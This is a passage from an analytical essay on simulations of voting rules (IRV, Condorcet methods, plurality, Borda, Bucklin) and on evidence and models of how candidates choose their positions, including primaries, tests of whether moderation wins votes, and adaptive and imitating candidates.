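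| Short ballots by distance, abstention and noise | 0.173 | 0.183 | 0.203 | +6% |

The gap between Condorcet and IRV shrinks because Condorcet winners become more extreme, not because IRV winners become more moderate. IRV's advantage over plurality also shrinks, from 28 per cent to 10 per cent.

Short ballots can change which candidate a Condorcet method elects. In the earlier electorate of 35 per cent liberals, 40 per cent conservatives and 25 per cent moderates, the median candidate was the Condorcet winner. If the liberals and conservatives rank only their favourites, the median candidate loses to Left by 35 to 25 and to Right by 40 to 25. Left still beats Right by 55 to 45 with the moderates' second choices, so a Condorcet method now elects Left, as IRV does.

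The results differ between states, which the averages don't show. With all the changes except random short ballots, the gap falls from 41 to 8 per cent in Michigan but only from 36 to 23 per cent in Alaska. One passage in the paper states Michigan's starting gap as 32 per cent, but the tabulated distances, 0.189 and 0.134, give 41.

Two rules can also have similar averages but often produce different winners. With Michigan's three-peaked electorate and the same changes, IRV and Condorcet elect different candidates in about 35 per cent of elections. IRV more often elects somewhat liberal or middle-of-the-road candidates, and Condorcet somewhat conservative ones.

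How much short ballots reduce the Condorcet advantage depends on why voters leave candidates off. McCune and colleagues set both kinds of short ballot to match American IRV elections, where about a third of voters rank only one candidate. Yet the gap falls to 3 per cent when voters leave candidates off because of distance, and is still 18 per cent when they do so at random. McCune and colleagues know of no thorough study of why people cast short ballots, and they have no data to support their choice of 0.14 for noise. They also concede that voters might rank more candidates under a Condorcet method, although they see no strong reason to expect it.

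Their results therefore cast doubt on the size of the Condorcet advantage but don't establish that it is small. They also don't show that IRV is the best choice. When ballots are shortened according to distance, and abstention and noise also apply, Borda winners are closest to the median in 21 of the two-peaked electorates and IRV winners are closest in one, Vermont. Bucklin winners are closest in the other 29. Bucklin adds voters' second choices to their first, then their third, until a candidate has a majority.

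### Where do the candidates come from?

The main objection to all these averages is that choosing a distribution of candidates means assuming something about how candidates behave. A relative dispersion of 1 means that candidates are as varied as the public, and 0.5 means that most of them stay near the centre. If candidates compete for votes as Downs expected, they should bunch together, and IRV and plurality have their lowest Condorcet efficiencies when candidates are bunched.

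The right distribution of candidate positions may also differ from rule to rule. In Merrill's elections with two uncorrelated issues, IRV has a higher Condorcet efficiency than plurality both when candidates are spread out (83 against 61 per cent) and when they are bunched (38 against 27 per cent). But if switching from plurality to IRV caused spread-out candidates to bunch, Condorcet efficiency would fall from 61 to 38 per cent. The winners would probably still be closer to the centre, because all the candidates would be. Comparing the two rules on the same draws would show neither change.

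One reply is to vary the distribution, as Chamberlin and Cohen did, and see which results still hold. IRV, Borda and Coombs all have a higher Condorcet efficiency than plurality at every dispersion in both tables. An analyst can therefore rank these three rules above plurality without knowing how spread out real candidates are, provided the spread is the same under each rule. The analyst does need to know the spread to rank IRV against Borda or approval voting.

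Both Atkinson and colleagues and McCune and colleagues avoid choosing a dispersion by drawing candidates from the voters. According to McCune and colleagues, both groups call this the citizen-candidate approach, but in a true citizen-candidate model citizens decide whether to run. Here every voter is equally likely to become a candidate under every rule, and parties and donors play no part in the selection. Drawing candidates from the voters also fixes relative dispersion at about 1 in every state. The fifty electorates are therefore a good test of how results depend on the voters, but they don't test the assumption that candidates are as spread out as voters.

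Drawing candidates from the voters also means that any change in the voters changes the candidates. Atkinson and Ganz (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, show how this can affect the results. They place one candidate at the median, 0, and draw one opponent from the voters on each side. If voters are evenly spread from −1 to 1, the median candidate receives, on average, a quarter of the first choices on each side.

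Suppose half of the right-wing voters between 0 and 1/2 move to between 1/2 and 1. By Atkinson and Ganz's formula, the median candidate's expected share on the right falls from 25 to 15.6 per cent. If instead half of those between 1/2 and 3/4 move to between 3/4 and 1, it rises to 26.6 per cent. If the opponent were still drawn from the original distribution, the shares would be 12.5 and 25 per cent. The entire gain in the second case therefore comes from assuming that candidates become more extreme when voters do.

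Analysts can also use the positions or rankings of real candidates, which can make a large difference. According to a report cited by Accurate Democracy, Nicolaus Tideman simulated rankings from survey data and found that even plurality elected the Condorcet winner in 95 per cent of three-candidate elections. With three candidates drawn evenly along a line, the figure was 61 per cent. Real contests may be easier for plurality because many of them have two strong candidates and a weak third, whereas random draws make all three equally strong on average. But like Alaska's ballots, such data can't show who would run under another rule or what positions they would take.

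Merrill suggested, based on the simulations, that under plurality, top-two runoffs and IRV, candidates who want to win would reach an equilibrium away from the median. Hayes explains that candidates near the centre are the most likely to win when candidates are more spread out than voters, but bunching favours the outer ones. At some dispersion in between, candidates at every distance from the centre should have the same chance of winning, so none would have a reason to move. Under Borda and approval voting, central candidates have an advantage whether or not the others are bunched.

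This is an inference, not a proof, because candidates' average chances could balance at some dispersion while one particular distance still offered a better chance than the rest. For plurality, though, it agrees with Cox's finding that three or more candidates who want votes can't all settle at the median. If Merrill is right, extreme bunching wouldn't last under IRV or plurality, and the lowest Condorcet efficiencies of these rules occur in elections that competition would tend to prevent. That weakens the objection based on Downs, whose argument for convergence was about two parties. But it also gives more reason not to use one distribution for every rule, because candidates would settle closer together under Borda or approval voting than under IRV.

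## Do real candidates take the positions that would win most votes?

Merrill's argument, like any argument from equilibrium, assumes that candidates go where their chances are best. Tomlinson and colleagues doubt that real candidates can work out where that is, which is one of their reasons for holding positions fixed. American politics seems to bear them out, since the Democrat and the Republican who compete for a seat in Congress usually stand well apart instead of meeting at the median. But people use that gap to support three different claims:

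- Candidates do not stand at the median.
- Candidates do not maximise votes.
- Candidates do not optimise at all: they fail to take the position that best serves their aims, whatever those are.

Nobody seriously disputes that American candidates take positions away from the median, but this doesn't show that they lose votes by doing so. Candidates who do lose votes may gain something more valuable in return. Only evidence that candidates fail to choose the positions that best serve their goals would support what Tomlinson and colleagues say about candidates' reasoning.

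### Good reasons to stand away from the median

Taking the median position can be risky when a new candidate might enter. Suppose two candidates compete under plurality, with voters spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both stand at 0.5, a third can enter at 0.49 and win with 0.495 of the vote. If they stand at 0.25 and 0.75, no entrant can get more than a quarter of the vote, so none can win.

Personal advantages also matter. In the model of *Does Ideological Polarization Lead to Policy Polarization?* (2025), two parties care about both office and policy. When one has a small electoral advantage, such as a better-liked candidate, both platforms shift towards the policy that party prefers. The stronger party can afford to be more extreme, and the weaker one has to moderate. (If the parties' own views are far enough apart, this may reverse.)

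Candidates also need support before the general election. Atkinson and Ganz describe American candidates as balancing their core supporters, who are increasingly polarised, against the whole electorate. Activists and donors can withhold work and money from a candidate who moves towards the centre, and primary voters can deny that candidate the nomination.

### Welch's model of primaries

Primaries can keep candidates away from the centre even if the candidates only want to win office. Welch (2026), in *Mutual Party Extremism*, works through a case with seven positions, from −3 on the left to +3 on the right. Two Democrats and two Republicans all choose their positions at the same time. Each party then holds a primary, and the winners keep their positions in the general election.

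Voters support the nearest candidate and take part in that candidate's primary. Some stay at home. In the main example, a voter who is d steps from the nearest candidate votes with probability 0.75 to the power d, so turnout is 75 per cent at one step and 56 per cent at two. The number of voters at position k is proportional to

100(1 − α) + 10α|k|,

where α measures polarisation. At α = 0 voters are evenly spread, and at α = 1 there is nobody at the centre. At α = 0.85 the weights are 15 at the centre, 23.5 one step out, 32 two steps out and 40.5 at each end.

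With these voters, a candidate at the median, 0, loses to one at +1 even without primaries. The candidate at +1 gets 50.9 per cent of the votes cast, losing the few voters at the centre but moving closer to the many at +2 and +3, more of whom then turn out. So a candidate who wanted only votes would have a reason to leave the median.

Now suppose both Democrats are at −2 and both Republicans at +2. Each candidate has a one-in-four chance of winning office. The table shows what happens if one Democrat moves while the other three stay put, using Welch's assumptions:

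| The Democrat's position | Share of the primary vote against the Democrat at −2 | Share of the general-election vote against a Republican at +2 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 43% | 47% |
| −2 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 36% | 50.5% |
| 0 | 31% | 52% |

A Democrat at −1 or 0 would win the general election but would lose the primary to the rival at −2. No candidate gains by moving alone, so these positions are an equilibrium. An analyst who looked only at the general election might wrongly conclude that a candidate was making a mistake by passing up votes.

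Welch calls this the primary trap. If both Democrats moved to −1 together, their party would be certain to win and each would have an even chance of taking office, but neither can make the move alone. The trap also depends on the Republicans being extreme. Against a moderate Republican, a Democrat at −2 would lose the general election, so winning the primary from there would be pointless.

The model shows that office-seekers can rationally stand far from the centre, but it doesn't predict that they will. With the same voters, two candidates at −1 and two at +1 are also in equilibrium. If α is above 0 but below about 0.80, there are three equilibria, including one with every candidate at the centre. The model is also very sensitive to α. When Welch starts with α = 0.90 on both sides and lowers it to 0.89 on the right, the Democrats jump across the centre from −2 to +1. No real party behaves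 like that, and Welch notes that closed primaries or strong party loyalty would prevent the jump.

Evidence that primaries have this effect is mixed. Atkinson and Ganz cite research by Brady and colleagues, who found that congressional candidates take positions closer to their primary voters than to the general electorate. *Candidate positioning and responsiveness to constituent opinion in the U.S. House* uses surveys to measure opinion in each district and finds evidence against explanations based on primary voters' positions. Its results fit better with candidates having their own policy aims or depending on others for resources. Welch mentions two studies in which direct primaries had little effect on polarisation or reduced it. His model can accommodate these findings because the trap arises only when the electorate is polarised and distant voters stay at home.

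### Do candidates adapt to their districts?

If candidates were competing for the median voter in their district, Democrats in conservative districts should take quite different positions from Democrats in liberal ones. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart (2001), in *Candidate Positioning in U.S. House Elections*, studied House candidates from 1874 to 1996. Throughout that period, candidates mainly adopted their national party's ideology and moderated it very little to suit local opinion. This is strong evidence against the idea that candidates converge on the district median, but weaker evidence that their positions are mistakes, since a candidate may depend on the national party for money and a reputation that voters recognise.

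Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) asked whether competition changes candidates' positions at all in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*. A candidate who is likely to win can follow personal conviction or please the party, while one likely to lose should have to compromise. So if a district becomes safer for Democrats for reasons unrelated to local opinion, both parties' candidates should become more liberal. The 2025 model of personal advantages implies the same shift.

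To find such changes, Lee and colleagues used close elections between 1946 and 1995. Districts that Democrats narrowly won should be much like those they narrowly lost, except that the winning party enters the next election with the advantage of holding the seat. They measured positions with the 0-to-100 scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, gives members of Congress based on how they vote. They had 915 cases in which the Democrat got between 48 and 52 per cent.

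The calculation has three steps.

1. After the next election, the member for a district that Democrats had narrowly won scored 21.2 points higher, on average, than the member for one they had narrowly lost.
2. Some of that difference arises simply because the seat is more likely to stay Democratic. Holding the seat raised the chance of a Democratic win by 0.48, and Democrats scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans from similar districts. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives 22.8 points.
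3. Subtracting 22.8 from 21.2 leaves about −1.6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That remainder is the part due to candidates changing their positions.

So the voters chose between two candidates but did not change either one's position. The result held in every decade and with other measures of voting records. Lee and colleagues suggest that candidates can't make credible promises to moderate, because voters expect a winner to do what he or she wanted all along. Announcing a more central platform would therefore achieve nothing.

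That explanation strongly favours treating positions as fixed, because a candidate who can't credibly move has no choice of position. But it applies to individual candidates, and a party can still nominate somebody else. Lee and colleagues leave open how candidates are selected. Their scores also come from votes in Congress, where party leaders apply pressure, and might miss changes in what candidates say in campaigns.

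A more direct test is to estimate how voters choose, compute the equilibrium positions for parties that want votes, and compare these with the parties' real positions. James Adams, Samuel Merrill and Bernard Grofman did this in a 2005 book on elections in the United States, France, Britain and Norway. They concluded that the more competitive parties generally stood close to the positions that would win them most support. The voters in their model are more complicated than those in the Hotelling–Downs model. For example, they have party loyalties, and some abstain when no party is close to them. Welch notes that such abstention pushes candidates away from the centre.

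If that is right, parties can be far from the median and still nearly maximise votes. However, voters may adopt the opinions of the party they already support. A party would then find many sympathetic voters around almost any position it had held for long, and the position would look like a good way to win votes even if nobody had chosen it for that reason.

### What politicians believe about their constituents

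A candidate can't deliberately take the best position without knowing roughly what voters want. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) used surveys from 2012 and 2014 that asked 3,765 politicians about opinion in their constituencies on nine issues. State legislative politicians from both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. In an earlier working paper on nearly 2,000 state legislative candidates, Broockman and Skovron (2013) found that conservatives were wrong by more than 20 percentage points on average.

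An error of that size can lead a candidate to take the less popular side of an issue. If 40 per cent of a district supports a policy and the candidate thinks 60 per cent does, the candidate may back it, believing it to be the popular choice. According to Good Authority, a political science site, a follow-up survey found that politicians had apparently learned nothing from campaigns or elections that would correct their mistakes.

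This is the best evidence that candidates fail to take the positions that would win most votes, at least if they want votes, but it explains only part of the gap between the parties. Overestimating voters' conservatism could lead a Republican to stand too far to the right of the median. A vote-seeking Democrat who made the same error would also stand too far to the right, but Democrats generally stand to the left. Their distance from the median needs another explanation, such as their own convictions or the demands of their supporters.

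### What extreme candidates have lost

If standing away from the centre is a mistake, candidates who do it should lose votes. Comparing moderate with extreme candidates doesn't measure this loss, because extreme candidates tend to run where their party is strong. *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?* (Hall 2015) avoided this problem by comparing House districts from 1980 to 2010 where an extreme candidate narrowly beat a more moderate one in a primary with districts where the extreme candidate narrowly lost. Hall inferred candidates' positions from who gave them money.

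When the extremist won the primary, the party's vote share in the general election fell by about 9 to 13 percentage points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 54 points. The party lost almost nothing in districts that were safe for it. In competitive districts, primary voters who chose the extremist got a candidate they agreed with but greatly reduced their party's chance of winning the seat.

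Later work has reduced that estimate. In 2018, Hall and Daniel Thompson used close primaries from 2006 to 2014 and again found a large penalty. In *Revising 'Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?'* (2025), they say that nobody should rely on this finding, because the political scientist Adam Bonica had alerted them to a problem in the sample. Where extremists narrowly won, their party's share of the previous presidential vote was already 6 to 12 points lower than where moderates narrowly won, a difference about as large as the supposed effect.

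After Hall and Thompson adjusted for the earlier presidential vote, seven of their eight estimates of the penalty were between 0 and 4 points of vote share, and most were not statistically significant. They found no such imbalance before 2006. Across 905 primaries from 1980 to 2012, the adjusted penalty is 4 to 5 points, well below the 2015 estimate but enough to decide a close race. They also warn that there are too few close primaries for this method to show whether the penalty has changed in recent elections.

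### The dispute over moderation

People, mostly Democrats, are now arguing heatedly about whether it has changed. Split Ticket's *Are Moderates More Electable?* (2025) compares caucuses, the groups that members of Congress join, and finds that in every election it examined, the more moderate a party's caucus was, the better its members did relative to expectations. Split Ticket, a group of election analysts, measures this with a "wins above replacement" score, which compares a candidate's result with the one its model predicts from the district's partisanship and demographics, incumbency, and campaign money.

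The New York Times editorial board made a similar case in 2025 by comparing candidates backed by centrist groups with all other candidates. Bonica and the data journalist G. Elliott Morris objected that many of the others had no money and no chance of winning, and that moderates were more often incumbents. In The Argument's *We checked The NYT's data. Moderates still win*, a Split Ticket analyst accepted part of the criticism and redid the analysis with Split Ticket's scores, this time comparing moderates with candidates backed by progressives. The moderates' advantage shrank but remained. The 20 candidates endorsed by the Blue Dogs, the most conservative Democratic group, did nearly nine points better in margin than the nine endorsed by the left-wing Justice Democrats. The analyst leaves open whether moderation caused this.

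In Boston Review (2026), Bonica and fellow political scientist Jake Grumbach argue that moderation once won votes but no longer has a consistent effect. They object that Split Ticket doesn't publish its full method, and say they tried dozens of reasonable models without finding an effect nearly as large. They also found that moderates who narrowly won Democratic primaries did no better in the general election than progressives who narrowly won theirs. Hall and Thompson's warning applies to this last test, since it uses close primaries to study recent elections. Bonica and Grumbach add that 21 of the 22 Democratic incumbents who lost competitive seats between 2016 and 2024 were moderates. That shows little, because by their own account moderates were running in nearly every competitive district.

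The two sides also disagree about how to measure ideology. *The New York Times' "Moderation Advantage" Is a Statistical Illusion* quotes the editorial's complaint that academic data on candidates' ideology can have little connection to what voters perceive. Bonica and Grumbach reply that when they measure ideology by voters' perceptions, the effect of moderation is smaller than with any other measure.

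Comparing candidates within the same precinct avoids some of these problems. Voters there see the same ballot, so if a moderate running for one office does better than a progressive from the same party running for another, differences in turnout or local partisanship can't be the reason. Researchers on both sides have used this method. *The Electoral Consequences of Ideological Persuasion*, a 2025 working paper by Bonica, Kasey Rhee and Nico Studen, covers elections from 2016 to 2022 and finds modest gains from moderation. *2026 Election Recap I* (Caley and Wertheimer 2026) scores candidates by how closely their websites and advertisements resemble the language of moderate or more extreme caucuses, and finds a larger advantage for moderates.

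Caley and Wertheimer also published 51 predictions on the day of the 2026 midterm elections. Ten days later they could check 46 of them, and 35 were right. Few people in this debate have published predictions that could be proved wrong, and the result is good evidence that moderates still had some advantage. But the advantage was a little over half as large as in 2020–2024.

The main estimates differ less than they appear to, because some are reported as vote share and others as margin. A one-point gain in vote share raises the margin by two points, since the opponent loses the point the candidate gains.

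| Estimate | Elections | Comparison | Moderates' advantage in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | House, 2024 | Democrats backed by moderate groups against those backed by progressive groups | Nearly 4 points |
| Caley and Wertheimer | 2020–2024 | Candidates about three standard deviations apart in ideology | 4 to 5 points |
| *The Electoral Consequences of Ideological Persuasion* | 2016–2022 | A shift of one standard deviation in the midpoint between the two candidates | 1.2 points |
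| Morris, in Boston Review | House, 2024 | A typical House Democrat against a moderate such as Jared Golden of Maine | 1.4 points |

The larger figures are for the distance between opposite wings of a party, and the smaller ones are for shorter moves. Four or five points over three standard deviations is about 1.5 points per standard deviation. This isn't exactly comparable to the 1.2 points in the third row, because the measures of ideology differ and the midpoint shifts only half as far as the candidate who moves. Still, the results of the two within-precinct studies are much closer than their conclusions suggest.

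There is also some agreement that moderate candidates' advantage has shrunk. Morris puts the decline at roughly 80 per cent since 2000. Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* describes research on state legislatures in which extreme candidates lost 2 to 5 points of vote share, and the effect was half as large in 2020 as in 2000. Bonica and Grumbach attribute the decline to national politics, with voters increasingly choosing a party and paying little attention to the local candidate's positions.

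The 2026 midterms did not settle whether moderate candidates win more votes. Democrats gained 41 House seats and eight Senate seats, with winners from every wing of the party. *Moderates Made Democratic Majorities*, from Third Way, a group that campaigns for moderate politics, argues that moderates did better than expected and won over Republican areas. *Did Moderate Democrats Really Outperform the Left?* (2026), from the socialist magazine Jacobin, concludes that moderates' advantage was tiny at best.

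Much of this depends on how well one expects an average candidate to do. One popular method adds the same national swing to every district. People's Policy Project's *How Do You Know Which Candidates Performed Well?* (2026) shows that this can mislead, because a candidate seeking to gain 10 points must persuade half of the remaining voters where the party already has 80 per cent, but only one in eight where it has 20 per cent. The method also credits a Democrat with votes that a scandal cost the Republican. Both are fair criticisms of simple comparisons between districts. Caley and Wertheimer avoid the first problem by comparing candidates within the same precinct, without using a swing from an earlier election. Scandals still affect their results, because a Democrat whose opponent is caught in one will tend to outrun other Democrats on the same ballot.

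### When staying put costs little

On the lower estimates, a typical House Democrat who does not moderate loses about 1.4 points of margin. Morris counts four House races in 2024 that Democrats lost by less than 1.5 points. For nearly all the other candidates, moderating would not have changed who won. In his newsletter, Strength In Numbers, he estimates that moderating would have raised a Democrat's chance of winning by only about 10 per cent.

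Moving toward the median voter can also hurt a candidate in the primary. The research on state legislatures found that extreme candidates do better in primaries, and that this advantage has not declined. So the reward for moderation in the general election has been shrinking while the risk in the primary has stayed the same. A candidate in a safe seat who ignores the median voter is probably judging the situation correctly. In a marginal seat, if the higher estimates are right, the same choice could lose the election. A party can lose its majority over a handful of such seats, but each candidate has to win a primary first.

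A small reward for moderation is also a problem for the spatial model. If most voters in a general election follow party labels and hardly notice the candidates' positions, a simulation that fills in ballots by each voter's distance from the candidates may misrepresent how people vote. Positions could matter more when several candidates from one party are on the ballot, as in Alaska, because the party label doesn't distinguish them.

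### Mistakes or other aims?

Strong evidence shows that candidates don't simply maximise votes in the general election. House candidates followed their national parties for more than a century, and an increase in electoral strength did not change how House members voted in Congress. Parties kept nominating extreme candidates even when those candidates still lost many votes. It is much harder to show that candidates fail to choose the positions that best serve their own goals, because none of these studies measures those goals. Some combination of policy aims, ambition and loyalty could justify almost any position.

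Limited knowledge is clearly part of the reason candidates don't take the positions that would win most votes. Politicians badly misjudge their constituents' views and seem slow to learn. But ignorance alone would not put Democrats so consistently on one side of the median and Republicans on the other. Other aims and pressures explain that pattern better, and the advantage of extreme candidates in primaries is direct evidence of one such pressure. Most likely, candidates pursue several goals at once and have a poor idea of what voters think.

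Holding positions fixed is more reasonable if candidates don't know which positions would win the most votes, or are slow to adopt them. Candidates who don't know this under plurality are unlikely to learn it quickly under a new rule, so the direct effect of a reform may be most of its effect for an election or two. Candidates with strong convictions are also unlikely to move, so holding positions fixed is reasonable for them too, as long as the same people keep running.

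Candidates who are successfully pursuing something other than votes may move after a reform, because it may change what gets them elected. In Welch's example, abolishing the primaries and leaving one candidate in each party would break the equilibrium at −2 and +2. Either candidate could then win by moving one step inwards, and they could settle at −1 and +1. Replacing plurality with IRV in the general election while keeping both primaries would not move either candidate, because only two candidates reach the general election, and plurality and IRV are identical with two candidates.

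## Candidates who imitate, search or reason a few steps ahead

Candidates who misjudge the voters can still learn from election results. They may keep a platform that wins, change one that loses, or copy another candidate's. Holding positions fixed omits this learning, while equilibrium analysis assumes it is complete.

In *A Behavioral Theory of Elections* (2011), Jonathan Bendor, Daniel Diermeier, David Siegel and Michael Ting argue that campaigns are too complex for anyone to find the best strategy. They compare a campaign to a chess game in which the board can change and new players can join. Staff try a theme, drop it if it goes badly and try another. Candidates therefore tend to repeat what has worked and avoid what has failed.

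Tomlinson and colleagues cite this book to support holding positions fixed. But the book's argument is against optimal positioning, and candidates who learn by trial and error still change their positions.

### Winners stay put and losers search

*Satisficing and Selection in Electoral Competition* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2005) models two parties that compete in a long series of elections with the same voters. The winner "satisfices" (settles for what is good enough) and keeps its platform. The loser always has at least a small chance of trying a platform it has never used.

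When platforms lie on a line and voters prefer the closest one, the winning platform eventually reaches the median. An incumbent can lose only to a platform closer to the median, so the winning platform never moves farther from it, and sooner or later a losing candidate tries the median.

The incumbent's platform can approach the median voter's position quickly even if the parties know nothing. Suppose voters are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and every new platform is a random point on that line. The incumbent's platform is then whichever one tried so far is closest to the median voter. After n platforms, its average distance from the median voter is 1/(2(n + 1)), or about 0.045 after ten.

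If the losing party occasionally picks a platform by mistake, and any platform could be that mistake, the winning platform ends up at the median in the long run. This holds whatever the party wants, whether a landslide or ideological purity, because voters elect a mistaken platform only when they prefer it to the current winning one.

The losing party never settles on a platform, because losing gives it a reason to change even if it is already at the median. Bendor and colleagues consider this a strength of the model, since real parties rarely adopt identical platforms. However, every long-standing winner in the model is at the median, while members of the House of Representatives are usually some distance from it.

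### Parties that search with polls

Parties can also test a platform before the election. Kollman, Miller and Page (1992), in *Adaptive Parties in Spatial Elections*, simulated two parties that adjust their platforms in response to polls, and got similar results from three methods of search:

- **Hill-climbing:** the party changes its platform slightly, keeps the change if it polls better, and repeats.
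- **Random search:** the party tests several nearby platforms and adopts the best.
- **Genetic algorithm:** the party starts with many platforms, copies those that poll best, swaps parts between them and makes occasional random changes.

In the 1992 model, the simulated parties could poll every voter. Kollman, Miller and Page (1993), in *Political Parties and Electoral Landscapes*, limited them to samples of 251 of the 2,501 voters. Ten issues with nine possible positions on each made about 3.5 billion platforms, and a party could test only a tiny fraction of them. Even so, by the fourth election the winning platforms were among the most central 1 per cent, however the voters' opinions were distributed.

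The two parties' platforms moved closer together but did not converge. Challengers almost always won the first election, but by the tenth they won only about a quarter of the time. A challenger could get stuck on a platform that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would have won. Challengers got stuck less often, and the parties ended up closer together, when voters cared most about the issues on which their own views were moderate.

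According to Bendor and colleagues, vote-seeking parties of this kind competing on a single line both end up at the median and stay there. In their own model, the loser moves away again. The two models differ only in whether a losing party tries another platform even when it can't find one that would win more votes. Whether Downs's prediction of identical platforms holds therefore depends on this assumption.

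In *Party Competition*, Laver and Sergenti (2011) simulate several parties at once, each following a simple rule. The chapter *A Baseline ABM of Party Competition* introduces three of these rules. A Sticker never moves. An Aggregator moves to the average position of its current supporters. A Hunter keeps going in the same direction if its last move won support, and otherwise turns and tries another. Later chapters add Predators, which move towards a successful rival, and Explorers, which try out positions near their own.

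These rules lead to very different positions. Two Aggregators facing evenly spread voters settle at 1/4 and 3/4, each in the middle of its own half. A Hunter that starts at 0.2 against a Sticker at 0.6, moving 0.05 at a time, gains votes until it reaches 0.6, where the two split the vote equally. It then turns back and from then on moves back and forth between 0.5 and 0.6. This keeps it close to its rival, where Hotelling advised the second shop to locate, even though the Hunter does not know where any voter stands.

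Laver and Sergenti find that party leaders who are content with a modest share of the vote often win more votes than rivals who keep searching for more. Fowler and Laver (2008), in *A tournament of party decision rules*, invited researchers to submit rules and ran them against each other. The most successful rule also satisficed in the short run and was "parasitic" on other parties' choices.

This research is less useful for comparing voting rules. *Governator vs. Hunter and Aggregator* points out that Laver and his co-authors measure success by vote share, whereas a single-winner rule can elect a candidate with fewer first choices than a rival. Most of these models also keep voters' opinions fixed. Geyer and Mellacher (2024) let opinions change and find that both voters and parties become more polarised when parties attract voters towards their own positions.

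### Levels of reasoning

Candidates may also try to anticipate their rivals, but only a few steps ahead. A level-0 candidate picks a position at random. A level-1 candidate picks the best position against level-0 rivals, a level-2 candidate picks the best position against level-1 rivals, and so on. Simulations that draw every candidate's position at random therefore model elections in which everyone is at level 0.

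Consider a level-1 candidate with two random rivals and evenly spread voters. With three candidates, each one's chance of winning from x is a third of the density calculated earlier for the winner's position:

| Position | Plurality | IRV | Any Condorcet method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.5% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 27.3% | 17.3% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 41.5% | 49.3% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 54.0% | 62.7% | 64% |
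| 0.5 | 58.3% | 66.7% | 100% |

The centre is the best position under all three rules. A candidate there wins with probability 7/12 under plurality and 2/3 under IRV, and we can check both figures directly. Half the time, both rivals are on the same side, and the central candidate has a majority. Otherwise, they are on opposite sides, at distances u and v from the centre. The central candidate then has (u + v)/2 of the vote, and the rivals have (1 − u)/2 and (1 − v)/2.

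Under plurality, the central candidate must beat both rivals, which happens in a sixth of these cases. Under IRV, the central candidate needs to beat only one of them to avoid elimination and win the final count, which happens in a third of these cases. The totals are 1/2 + 1/12 = 7/12 for plurality and 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 for IRV.

So three level-1 candidates all stand at 0.5, and both rules elect a candidate at that position. The rules differ at level 2. A candidate who expects two rivals at 0.5, splitting their votes equally, can win under plurality from anywhere between 1/6 and 5/6 except 0.5 itself. The theory gives no single position for level 2, so level-3 candidates have no definite position to respond to.

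Under IRV, a candidate who leaves the centre can't win. Either that candidate drops out first, or one of the two at the centre does and the other inherits the votes and wins. Level-2 candidates therefore stay at 0.5, and so does everyone at higher levels. (Under the left–right split described earlier, leaving the centre is a losing move under plurality too.)

With more random rivals, the best position under plurality moves outwards. A candidate with rivals on both sides gets half the gap between the nearest two, and the gaps shrink as the field grows. A candidate with rivals on only one side gets every voter on the other side, plus half the gap to the nearest rival. For a candidate at 0.5, the chance that all rivals are on one side is 50 per cent with three candidates, 12.5 per cent with five and 0.4 per cent with ten. At 0.25, it is 62.5, 32 and 7.5 per cent.

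Candidates near the end of the line have fewer voters to keep, but in a large field they also need fewer to win. With 100 candidates, the winner typically has about 3 per cent of the vote. A candidate at 0.03 gets more than that whenever nobody stands further left, which happens about 5 per cent of the time. The candidate doesn't win in all of those cases, but the average candidate wins only 1 per cent of the time.

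Under IRV, the exclusion zone limits this outward movement. A candidate outside the interval from 1/6 to 5/6 can win only if every rival is further from the centre. With k candidates, the chance of that is less than (1/3)^(k − 1), which is below the average chance of 1/k, so the best position is always inside the zone.

### Copying the winners

Candidates who copy winners don't need to think about their rivals. In Tomlinson and colleagues' model of imitation, each generation consists of a very large number of elections, all with k candidates and the same evenly spread voters.

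1. Each candidate copies the position of a randomly chosen winner from the previous generation.
2. Plurality decides every election.
3. The new winners' positions become the pool for the next generation to copy.

Biologists call this kind of process replicator dynamics. A type becomes more common if it reproduces faster than average, and here winning an election is the equivalent of reproducing.

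With two candidates, the one closer to the centre wins, so the winner is outside a given interval around the centre only if both candidates are. This means the share of positions outside the interval is squared in each generation. If positions start evenly spread from 0 to 1, 80 per cent are outside the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. Over the next four generations, that share falls to 64, 41, 17 and 3 per cent.

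Tomlinson and colleagues prove that positions also converge on the centre with three or four candidates, provided the initial distribution of candidates is symmetric, includes some near the centre and has no positive share of them at any single point. For three candidates, if p is the share to the left of a given point in the left half, the share there in the next generation is at most (3/4)p + p³. The share outside 0.4 to 0.6 is then at most 36 per cent after five generations and 10 per cent after ten. Convergence is much slower with four candidates and doesn't happen with five or more.

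The reason is again the danger of having rivals on both sides. Suppose all the candidates are between 1/4 and 3/4. A candidate with a rival on each side gets less than a quarter of the vote, because the gap between those rivals is less than 1/2. The leftmost and rightmost candidates each get more than a quarter, so one of them wins.

A candidate at the exact centre therefore wins only if all k − 1 rivals are on the same side, which has probability 2 × (1/2)^(k−1), or (1/2)^(k−2). The average candidate's chance of winning is 1/k. Dividing the first by the second gives k(1/2)^(k−2), the factor by which the density of candidates at the centre changes in each generation:

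| Candidates | Chance of winning from the centre | Average chance | Factor per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 1/5 | 5/8 |
| 6 | 1/16 | 1/6 | 3/8 |

With four candidates, the borderline case, the density at the exact centre stays the same while candidates accumulate on either side and move slowly inwards. With five, the density at the centre falls by more than 90 per cent in five generations. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that if five or more candidates start evenly spread between 1/4 and 3/4, the range from 0.34 to 0.66 eventually empties.

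Tomlinson and colleagues haven't proved where candidates end up when their starting positions are spread across the whole line. In simulations with five, six or seven candidates, positions tend to form two clusters near 1/4 and 3/4, although with six or seven the outcome is sensitive to small chance asymmetries. With eight, there seem to be four clusters. They compare the two-cluster pattern to Duverger's law, the observation that plurality tends to produce two-party systems. But each simulated election still has at least five candidates, so the two clusters are shared platforms, not two parties that have driven out the rest.

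### Changing what candidates copy

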